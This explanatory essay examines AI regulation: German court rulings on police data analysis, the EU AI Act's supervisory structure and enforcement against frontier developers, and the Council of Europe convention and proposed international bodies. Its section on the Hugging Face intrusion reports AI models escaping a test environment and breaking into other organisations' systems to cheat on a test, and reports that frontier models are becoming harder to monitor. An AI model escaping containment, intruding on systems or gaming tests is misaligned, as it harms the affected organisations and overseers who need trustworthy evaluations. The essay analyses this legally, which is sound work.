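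Neither statute met the conditions. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains that the judges assessed what the statutes permitted, even though Palantir's software could not yet do all of it. That was sensible, because otherwise a software update could have made the intrusion much worse without any change in the law.

The court declared Hamburg's provision void. Police in Hesse relied on theirs, so the court let them keep using it until parliament replaced it, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest. In the meantime, officers in Hesse needed concrete grounds to suspect that someone had committed a particularly serious crime, and had to expect similar crimes that would endanger lives or the security of the state. They also had to justify each analysis in writing and leave out data from intrusive sources such as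 phone tapping and informants.

### The AI Act's limits on predicting crime

The AI Act, adopted a year later, regulates the AI systems themselves. Article 5 bans systems that use only a profile or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Systems that use more than a profile to predict offending are generally "high-risk", which means they are lawful but must meet requirements such as data quality and human oversight.

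Both sets of rules require facts before the police can use software to direct suspicion at someone, but the facts required differ. Suppose the police use AI to predict burglaries from people's past convictions and recent movements. The Act's ban would probably not apply, because the prediction does not rest on a profile alone. The German thresholds would forbid the same analysis if it intruded deeply into people's lives, since a burglary does not usually threaten life or the security of the state. The German rules also cover software that links databases without using AI.

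The Act is stricter than German constitutional law in one respect, because it bans predictions based only on a profile, however great the danger. German constitutional law could allow even very intrusive analysis when there is an identifiable danger to life, subject to safeguards.

A German police force therefore has to comply with both the constitutional thresholds and the AI Act. The thresholds should still apply alongside the Act because they govern when the police may analyse personal data, and the EU's 2016 directive on police data expressly allows member states to provide stronger safeguards.

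### When a stricter national standard may apply

EU law does not always allow stronger national protection. The leading case is *Melloni* (2013). An Italian court had convicted Stefano Melloni of bankruptcy fraud in his absence and sentenced him to ten years in prison. Spain arrested him under a European arrest warrant. The Spanish Constitutional Court read the constitution as allowing surrender only if Italy offered him a retrial. It asked the EU Court of Justice whether it could insist on this condition, since Article 53 of the EU Charter provides that the Charter does not reduce the rights that national constitutions recognise "in their respective fields of application".

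The Court of Justice refused. EU legislation already specified when a state must surrender someone convicted in their absence, and Melloni's own lawyers had defended him at the trial. If each state could add conditions, the rule would differ from one state to another. Farahat and Violante explain that national rights may apply to the implementation of EU law only if they compromise neither the Charter's level of protection nor the primacy, unity and effectiveness of EU law. On the same day, in *Åkerberg Fransson*, a Swedish case about tax penalties, the Court confirmed that states have more freedom to apply their own standards where EU law does not entirely determine what they do.

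The German Constitutional Court adopted much the same distinction on 6 November 2019, in two rulings on the right to be forgotten. The first complaint, which succeeded, came from a man convicted of murdering two people on a yacht in 1981. He objected that searches for his name still turned up old articles in the online archive of *Der Spiegel*. EU data protection law lets member states set their own rules for journalism, so the judges applied the Basic Law. They presumed that German rights would also satisfy the Charter unless there were specific signs otherwise.

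The second complaint came from a businesswoman who wanted Google to stop listing a television report about how she had treated an employee. EU law fully harmonised the rules for search engines, so the court applied the Charter directly for the first time, and rejected her complaint. Farahat and Violante consider this ruling at least as bold as *Solange I*, because a national constitutional court began to enforce EU fundamental rights as its own standard. They add that courts in other member states had already done so, and that national courts might now read the Charter in different ways. The duty to make a preliminary reference limits that risk if courts comply with it.

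The question for AI is therefore how much choice a particular EU rule leaves to the member states. This can range from none to a good deal across the articles of a single regulation.

A developer might refuse to give the AI Office its internal safety records on a frontier model, citing a broad national right against self-incrimination. The AI Act creates both the duty to provide the records and the Commission's power to demand them, and it leaves member states no choice about either. Under *Melloni* the national right cannot excuse the developer, because companies could otherwise escape scrutiny by settling in the most protective country. The developer can rely on the Charter before the EU courts, but that would probably not let it withhold the records. The Court of Justice has long held that companies must hand over existing documents, though they need not admit to breaking the law.

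The AI Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding kidnapping victims or preventing an imminent threat to life. Even for those purposes, it is lawful only if a member state authorises it, and the state may impose stricter limits. If Germany authorised every permitted use and a commuter whose face the police scanned at a station complained, the German Constitutional Court could review the statute under the Basic Law and strike down part of it, and EU law would not prevent this.

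That freedom does not extend to allowing what the Act forbids, such as scanning crowds for shoplifters. A government might ask to do this by arguing, as the French prime minister did about phone records, that its constitution requires more effective policing, but *Melloni* would not support a national court that agreed.

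## The EU AI Act: who supervises frontier models

The AI Act sets out in detail which authorities can step in when a company's AI looks dangerous. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed which authorities hold that power in July 2026, shortly before the rules on frontier models became enforceable.

Supervision under the Act depends largely on the difference between a model and a system. A general-purpose AI model is the trained core that can do many different tasks. An AI system is a product that people use, and it may run on such a model. Examples include OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and a recruitment tool that another company builds on OpenAI's model.

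### Who supervises what

The table follows the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| What needs supervision | Who supervises it | Article |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models, including those with systemic risk | The Commission alone, through the AI Office | 88 |
| AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the model | The AI Office alone, with exceptions | 75(1)(a) |
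| AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine | The AI Office alone | 75(1)(b) |
| Most other AI systems | National market surveillance authorities | 74 and 79 |
| AI systems that the EU's own institutions use | The European Data Protection Supervisor | 74(9) |

The exceptions in the second row mostly cover fields that already have specialised supervisors. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in the courts. They also supervise certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

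Under Article 3(47), every reference to the AI Office means the Commission, so the Office's decisions are legally the Commission's.

A single case can involve both the AI Office and a national authority. The AI Office supervises OpenAI as the provider of ChatGPT, while a national authority supervises an employer whose staff use it. If someone complains about what the chatbot did at work, the two authorities must first agree whether the fault lies in the product or in its use.

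The AI Board, on which member states sit, is one of two other bodies that advise the AI Office. The Office must consult the Board before it evaluates a model (Article 92), but the Board has no veto. Until now, the country holding the EU's rotating presidency has supplied the Board's chair. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Board endorsed rules in November under which it will elect a chair for two years, which may soon make it a little more independent of governments' timetables.

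The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the provider and state the facts and reasons behind it. The Commission may then use its powers after informing the Board, but it doesn't have to. The Panel can also ask the Commission to demand information the Panel needs for its work (Article 91(3)).

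A national authority that suspects ChatGPT of breaking the Act can only ask the AI Office to look into it. Article 75(2a) requires a reasoned request, and the Office must take "utmost account" of it. Within four months, the Office must announce that it will act or explain why it won't. If the suspicion concerns the model itself, Article 88(2) allows a similar request but sets no deadline for an answer. The Office must notify the national authority before it restricts, on that country's market, an AI system the Office supervises (Article 75(1d)), but it does not need the authority's consent.

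The legislators justified this centralisation by the reach and impact of such systems and the need for coherence. That is reasonable, since 27 authorities would waste much effort testing the same model. But if the AI Office misjudges a model or takes too long, no national regulator can use the Act to protect people in the meantime. It would have to rely on other laws, which the Act leaves in place. Italy's data protection authority used data protection law in 2023, before the Act existed, to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT went offline there for about a month.

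### The safeguard procedure

The Act has a procedure for disagreements between countries over the systems that national authorities supervise. One authority can restrict a product immediately, and if anyone objects, the Commission confirms or overturns the restriction.

Suppose a French company sells software that infers call-centre workers' emotions from their voices. Article 5 bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. Germany's authority thinks the software breaks the ban, while the company replies that it detects dangerous levels of stress and so serves safety. The case would then go through these steps:

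1. The German authority evaluates the software. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the product within 15 working days at most (Article 79(2)).
2. If the company does not comply, the authority provisionally restricts the software in Germany. It must notify the Commission and the other member states, with the evidence and the company's arguments (Article 79(5) and (6)).
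3. Other national authorities and the Commission normally have three months from that notification to object. Because this case concerns a banned practice, they have 30 days.
4. If nobody objects, the law treats the German measure as justified, and the other countries' authorities must ensure that suitable restrictions apply in their markets too (Article 79(8) and (9)).
5. If France objects, the Commission consults the German authority and the company, and decides whether the measure is justified. It normally has six months from the original notification, or 60 days for a banned practice (Article 81(1)).
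6. If the Commission supports Germany, every member state must restrict the software. If it does not, Germany must lift its restriction (Article 81(2)).

The Commission's time limit runs from the notification, not the objection, so if France objects on the thirtieth day, the Commission has only 30 days left. Germany's restriction stays in force throughout, so the public is protected during the dispute and the delay hurts the company.

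This arrangement is better than the ones the constitutional courts had to improvise, because Germany can act immediately on its own judgment, the other countries get a say, and everyone knows when the dispute will end. The Commission's position is more awkward, because it can object to a national measure on the ground that it breaks EU law and then rule on its own objection.

A country that doesn't object to another country's finding within three months is also treated as agreeing, and has to act on it. This includes countries that can't object because they have not yet set up a working authority.

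Article 82 covers the harder case of a high-risk system that meets every requirement of the Act but that a national authority still considers dangerous. The authority can order the company to remove the risk and must inform the Commission, which decides whether the order is justified. The Commission must begin consultations "without undue delay", but the Act sets no deadline for its decision.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, national authorities can use the procedure mainly to enforce the bans in Article 5 and the transparency rules in Article 50. More importantly, the procedure does not cover frontier models, or most products that the models' developers sell under their own names. No other part of the Act lets a country restrict first and argue afterwards, so countries cannot do this in the cases where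 the danger could be greatest.

### Which court reviews which decision

A company that wants to overturn a Commission decision sues in the EU's General Court, normally within two months, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The EU courts can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A company that objects to a national authority's order goes to that country's courts, which can ask the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling if the case depends on the meaning of the Act.

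The safeguard procedure can produce both kinds of decision in one dispute. In the example, the French company could challenge the original restriction in a German court. Once the Commission had confirmed the restriction, the German court could no longer reject the Commission's finding itself, because under *Foto-Frost* only the Court of Justice may invalidate an EU act. The company would also have to act in time, because the Court held in *TWD Textilwerke Deggendorf* (1994) that a company that clearly could have challenged a Commission decision directly, but missed the deadline, cannot challenge it later through a national court.

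The AI Office may inspect premises in the Union belonging to companies whose AI systems it supervises. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks under Article 75a(4) that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask the Office why it suspects a breach and how serious the breach would be. The judge may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's file, and only the Court of Justice may rule on whether the Office's decision is lawful.

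National judges have worked under nearly the same limits in EU competition cases for two decades. But a national constitution might require a judge to be satisfied that a search is necessary before allowing it. The Act does not allow that stricter standard, so under *Melloni* it would override the constitution. If a constitutional court ever refuses to apply an obligation under the AI Act, the case could well involve a search of a company's offices, because protection against searches is an old constitutional right and the judge would have to act within hours or days.

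### National security

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not affect the member states' powers over national security, whichever body they entrust with the work. It also does not apply to AI systems that companies or governments supply or use "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes.

The second rule doesn't fit frontier models well. These models are rarely made for one purpose, and the rule mentions only AI systems, while the Act's research exclusions also mention models. A developer therefore can't avoid supervision of a general-purpose model just because an intelligence service is one of its customers.

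The government would rely on the first rule if the AI Office ordered the model's withdrawal. The Commission would cite the phone records rulings, in which a national security purpose did not take a case outside EU law. But those rulings concerned duties that governments imposed on companies, whereas here the Union would be taking a tool away from a security service. No court has ruled on whether that difference matters.

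The AI Office could avoid much of this conflict by leaving the intelligence agency's copy of the model alone. A separate system that only the agency uses would fall outside the Act, and the Office could still remove the model from public sale. That would not work if the agency's copy were itself dangerous, for instance because thieves might steal it.

### Research and testing before release

The Act contains two research exclusions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

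These exclusions are meant to exempt scientists, but their scope is unclear. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish their code and models on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face, as is normal in the field, may become liable under the Act.

With frontier developers, the worry is instead that the exclusion covers too much. A company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, and tests for dangerous abilities take place in that period. If Article 2(8) covers everything before release, the AI Office cannot enforce the Act's safety duties until the model reaches the market.

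But Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may arise from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" seems to add nothing if the Act ignores everything before release. One way to reconcile the two articles is that a company takes on these duties once it has a model with systemic risk on the EU market, and must then also control the risks from how it develops that model and its later versions. On the other reading, the duty covers a particular model's development only in retrospect, after that model has gone on sale. The text allows both readings, and each side has a reason to press its own, since the choice decides whether the Commission has any power over a laboratory's internal work.

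### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce the duties of model providers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves took effect. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that a provider can be fined just for refusing to answer a request for information. The AI Office's sole authority over certain AI systems also took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

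*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the detailed rules for cases about models. Evaluators can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and for the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). They can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what they tested. An accused company gets at least 21 days to answer the European Commission's preliminary findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full file under confidentiality terms, except for internal papers of the Commission, the Board, the Panel and national authorities.

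Article 5(3) of these rules may be challenged in court. It lets the Commission order urgent interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. The article sets no end date for such an order. As its legal basis, the Commission cites two articles of the Act, which concern the arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. A developer could argue that a power to ban a model in an emergency is too important to create in rules of procedure. The Commission could reply that Article 93 of the Act already lets it require a provider to withdraw a model, so an interim version adds little. That reply is plausible, but under Article 5(3) the infringement need only be apparent, so the dispute would be about whether the Commission may lower the standard of proof by its own regulation.

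The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes a change from the cooperative approach of the previous year. Each request was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The title could mislead a company that knew only the rules on AI systems, which let it decline to answer a "simple request", but Article 91, which covers models, obliges the provider to reply.

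Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions after tests in the summer in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers and an Anthropic model broke into those of three organisations. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the Office found them insufficient. According to Uuk's summary, the Commission asks how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have since changed. It also asks about reports that new frontier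 models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported that proceedings against both companies could begin in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Digital Omnibus now requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget. Uuk describes an open letter in which several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the strictest duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves.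 The signatories ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. A regulator that cannot repeat a developer's tests will struggle to defend its conclusions in court, whichever standard of review the judges apply.

National authorities started late as well. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name them. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* describes significant hurdles in setting them up in many countries. The European Parliament and Council gave the delay as one reason for the 2026 amendments. Postponing the high-risk rules gives governments time to catch up, but the bans already need enforcing.

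### Who could act on the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test.

The AI Act applies to both companies even though they are American, because Article 2 covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Commission can therefore ask OpenAI about its models. Article 88 gives the Commission sole responsibility for them, so no national AI authority can open a parallel case.

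The Commission's power to ask questions is fairly secure, because Article 91 lets it request any information necessary to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. OpenAI sells models with systemic risk in Europe and has to manage their risks. An escape from one of its test environments is good evidence of how well it does so, and would be even if neither of the escaped models had ever been on sale.

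A fine for the escape itself would be harder to defend. Lawyers have objected that both companies' incidents happened during tests, which Article 2(8) excludes. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) accordingly treats the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape before release at all. The Commission has three possible answers:

- **The model was already on the market.** The exclusion ends when a model goes on sale. Stan describes one of the two models, Sol, as OpenAI's flagship. If Europeans could already use Sol in July, later tests of it were not tests "prior to" its release. This argument would not cover a second model that was still unreleased.
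- **The test took place in the real world.** Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's computers were certainly real. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. An escape that nobody planned does not fit that definition well.
- **OpenAI failed to assess a risk from development.** People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This relies on the broad reading of Article 55, which no court has confirmed.

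The first answer is the safest because it depends on a date rather than a disputed reading of the Act. The third would give the Commission much more power over frontier developers, and OpenAI would have strong reason to contest it before the General Court. A member state with its own AI company might support OpenAI there, to keep the Commission out of research laboratories.

It is also unclear whether the Act required OpenAI to report the intrusion. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, which Article 3(49) defines by their results, such as a death, serious harm to property, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. An intrusion into a software platform might meet this definition if it exposed personal data. It might not if it caused only alarm and repair costs, although a regulator could learn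 more from it about the danger of losing control of a model than from many incidents that meet the definition.

A national AI authority could only ask the Commission to use its powers, but other national authorities have powers outside the Act. If the models reached Europeans' personal data, data protection authorities could investigate. Prosecutors could treat a break-in at a European company as a computer crime, but those offences generally require intent, and OpenAI's staff did not mean the models to attack anyone. Where the incidents affected the EU may therefore determine whether these authorities can act, though none of them is responsible for deciding whether OpenAI tests its models safely.

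### Conflicts the Act settles and conflicts it leaves

The Act deals well with disputes between regulators because it names a single supervisor or decision-maker for each dispute, but it is much weaker on disputes about its own scope.

| Conflict | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Two authorities both want to supervise a frontier model | The Commission alone is responsible |
| One country restricts a system that another accepts | The Commission decides within six months, or 60 days for a banned practice |
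| A country thinks the AI Office is too lenient | The country may ask for action, but the AI Office decides |
| A government's security service depends on a model that the Office wants to withdraw | A general protection for national security, whose limits courts must set |
| A model causes harm before its release | An exclusion for testing, whose limits courts must set |

A government could take the third conflict to court too, because the EU treaties let member states sue the Commission for failing to act. If the AI Office had given reasons for refusing, the government would probably have to challenge the refusal instead, and the judges would hesitate to order an investigation that the Act leaves to the Office's discretion.

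The last two conflicts should reach the EU courts before any constitutional court, since they concern the meaning of an EU regulation. But if the Commission claimed power over laboratories' internal research and the EU courts agreed, a government might ask a national court for ultra vires review, arguing that its parliament had never approved such a power. The national court might be willing to conduct that review even though the Court of Justice ruled against such reviews in December 2025.

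The Act also leaves open how closely judges should examine the AI Office's technical findings, the issue that divided the courts in *Weiss*. It gives the EU courts full power over the amount of a fine, so they can replace the Commission's figure with their own. An order to withdraw a model gets only the ordinary, more deferential review, although it could cost a developer far more than a fine, and annulling it could leave the public exposed.

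## The Council of Europe convention and the proposed international AI body

The AI Act applies to any company that sells AI in Europe, but it cannot make other countries supervise their own developers. That would require an agreement between governments. One AI treaty still needs ratifications, and in autumn 2026 governments proposed several looser arrangements. The treaty and the proposals can be compared on four points: whether each can bind anyone, who reviews its decisions, what happens when a state or the AI Office disagrees, and whether it can act against a country that stays outside.

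### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe's 46 member states drafted the Framework Convention on AI with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Preparatory work began in 2019, and the treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

Under the Council of Europe convention (2024), each state promises to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to decommissioning. The convention sets out broad principles, such as human dignity, equality, privacy, transparency and accountability, which each state applies in a way that suits its own legal system.

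The rules on remedies are more concrete. Suppose a public authority uses an AI system to assess disability claims and cuts a woman's payments. The state must ensure that the authority documents the system and that she gets enough information to contest the decision and, where appropriate, the use of the system. She must also be able to complain to a competent authority. But the state must provide these remedies only to the extent that its other international obligations require them and its legal system allows them.

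States must also identify, reduce and monitor the risks that AI poses to rights. This includes testing systems before their first use, "where appropriate". Each state must consider whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium, though it alone decides.

The convention has no special rules for frontier models and no equivalent to the AI Act's category of models with systemic risk. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) notes that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. If a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, the convention would apply only through its general duty to address risks to human rights, presumably the right to life.

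The convention's research exclusion, however, is in one respect better drafted than the AI Act's. Both texts exclude development before release. The Act still covers planned trials in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape fits that description poorly. The convention still covers testing that has "the potential to interfere with human rights", so it could cover an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face, if the models might have exposed people's data.

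### Companies and national security

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state must either apply the convention's main duties or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time.

The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* already differ on how the convention will be applied. Norway will apply the main duties to companies, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will apply the duties through the AI Act, supported by other EU laws. A developer could therefore face enforceable duties in Norway and much softer measures in Ukraine under the same treaty. Ukraine's measures must still conform with the convention's purpose, but that standard is loose, and a government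 might try to meet it with voluntary guidance.

The convention does not cover national defence. A state also need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. This exclusion is wider than the AI Act's, which covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or security purposes. In the phone records cases, the Court of Justice held that EU law applies to security duties that governments impose on companies. The convention's wording does not treat such duties separately, so a government that ordered a company to scan messages for security reasons could plausibly claim the exclusion.

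The convention avoids one kind of conflict by setting only a minimum standard. Article 21 preserves existing rights, and Article 22 lets states give more protection. A constitutional court therefore does not breach the convention by protecting people more strongly than it requires, whereas under *Melloni* a stricter national standard can breach EU law.

### The EU clause

Article 27(2) of the convention is what lawyers call a disconnection clause. On matters the convention covers, EU member states that join must follow EU rules in their dealings with one another and apply the convention in full in their dealings with other parties.

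Suppose France, Italy and Switzerland had joined the convention, and Italian police used an AI system that left suspects without a proper remedy. If France objected, EU law would govern the dispute and the Court of Justice could decide it, but if Switzerland objected, Italy would have to answer to it under the convention. The clause assigns each pair of countries a set of rules in advance, so nobody has to decide which legal order ranks higher.

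EU rules apply "without prejudice to the object and purpose" of the convention, but no court is responsible for deciding whether they meet that condition. The Court of Justice would insist on its own reading of EU law, while Switzerland could argue that EU law did not meet the condition.

The clause has little effect for now because no EU member state has signed the convention individually. The EU joined on its own behalf, and under the EU treaties its international agreements also bind its member states. The Commission's proposal for the decision to join, excerpted on EU Monitor, provides for the convention to take effect in the Union "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. The convention will therefore make little difference to people in the EU. It could matter more in countries like Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where the AI Act is not domestic law.

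### Disputes without a judge

If two parties disagree about what the convention means, Article 29 requires them to negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice. They can go to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of government representatives, but it can only make recommendations and help them reach a friendly settlement. The convention creates no court, inspectors or penalties, and individuals cannot bring an international complaint under it. Someone whose rights a state's AI system has violated can still use the older European Convention on Human Rights to bring a case before the European Court of Human Rights.

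Supervision is mainly national, and each state must name at least one independent and impartial body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. Each state must also report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. These reports cover what the state has done about both public authorities and companies, which might embarrass a government that has done nothing. A state that found this too embarrassing could leave the convention on about three months' notice.

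Governments would have struggled to agree on a stronger system. Any tribunal with binding powers would have had to respect the autonomy of EU law, a requirement that has kept the EU out of the European Convention on Human Rights for decades. It would also have needed the consent of the United States and other countries outside Europe. The drafters left out any means of enforcing the treaty against governments, which made it possible for many of them to sign.

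### One ratification out of five

The convention is not yet in force. Twenty states and the EU had signed it by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Fifteen of these states belong to the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

Only the EU has ratified the convention, in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. Even if four more ratifications arrived in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until April 2027 because of the waiting period.

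### The Finnish and Norwegian call

In September 2026 Finland and Norway led a call for something more ambitious. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carries the names of European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

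They want companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. One such threshold might be the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon.

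The wording creates few firm commitments. To "enable" verification could mean sending inspectors or only publishing a testing method. The institution could bring states together for discussion, but the call does not mention a power to stop a model's release. It also leaves open who would set the thresholds and who would decide that a model had crossed one. The decision that a model had crossed a threshold would matter most, because a developer or its government could dispute the test results, just as a company can dispute the AI Office's.

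*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed by 22 September. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during the UK's coming presidency of the G20, a group of major economies.

### The American objection

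On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Serious arguments support this position, though his wording is a slogan.

Many of the leading developers are American. If every state had a vote in the new institution, governments with no frontier developers could restrict American companies while losing little themselves, and American voters could not remove the officials responsible. Inspections would also expose valuable secrets to officials from many countries, some of them rivals. China had not signed either, so the rules might slow only the countries that followed them.

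Poiares Maduro's defence of EU law suggests a reply on the question of votes. People in other countries bear some of the risk from American models but cannot vote in American elections, so they have a claim to be heard, though not necessarily to decide. A practical reply is that the United States would have more influence over a global body it helped to design than over the EU institutions that wrote the AI Act, where it has no seat. American developers that sell in Europe already have to follow that Act.

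The fears about secrets and cheating are harder to answer. They are good reasons to give such a body narrow powers, strict confidentiality rules and a way to check that every member complies, but they do not show that countries are better off with no shared body.

The midterm elections may not have changed the American position much. Uuk, summarising the *Financial Times*, reports that the EU renewed its push for a global pact after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Von der Leyen saw an opening to work with Congress but expected it to take time. Congress cannot join a treaty by itself, because the US constitution gives the president the power to make treaties, with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

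### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested a body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The G20 set up that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to coordinate the authorities that supervise banks and markets. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported that the proposed board would evaluate AI models before their release.

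Those two descriptions don't quite match. The Financial Stability Board leaves the examination of individual banks to national and regional supervisors. It decides by consensus, and its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Its standards become binding when legislators adopt them. In 2015, for example, it agreed how much loss-absorbing funding the largest banks should hold, and the EU wrote a version of that standard into law in 2019.

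A board that followed this model would fit easily into Europe's legal order. The EU could adopt the board's standards by regulation, and the Court of Justice would review that regulation as it reviews any other. If the AI Office disagreed with a standard, the EU could block it or decline to adopt it. But the board could not keep a dangerous AI model off the market. A board that tested AI models itself would need access to them, staff who could run the tests, and a rule for when its results contradict the AI Office's. Canada does not appear to have published a charter that would settle these points.

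The idea still has support. According to Uuk, the open letter calling for full enforcement of the AI Act also asked EU leaders to back the board. *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Solomon called on 3 December for something to be set up very quickly.

### The Paris Call

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call, which President Macron hosted at the Élysée Palace on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI.

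The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository for findings that are safe to publish. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories will only explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on serious incidents would help.

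Developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut down their models "including during training and internal use". Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these stages, so OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly promised something that the Commission might struggle to require of them.

Nobody can enforce the promise directly. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. Breaking the promise might still have legal consequences in some cases, because EU consumer law can treat a company as misleading its customers if it claims to follow a code of conduct but breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in that code. Most of the Paris promises are too vague for that, but the promise of a shutdown mechanism is verifiable.

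The declaration also fits poorly with the EU's division of powers. It refers to safety standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities", but in the EU only the Commission supervises frontier models. The Commission is on neither list of signatories. In a binding treaty, that wording could have led to a dispute over whose standards a developer had to follow.

Official versions of the Paris Call differ on verification. The French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version list it among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. Three days after the Paris meeting, the United Kingdom and Norway agreed to promote compatible AI rules and share testing methods. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expressly creates no rights or obligations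 under international or domestic law.

### The UN's one-year target

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

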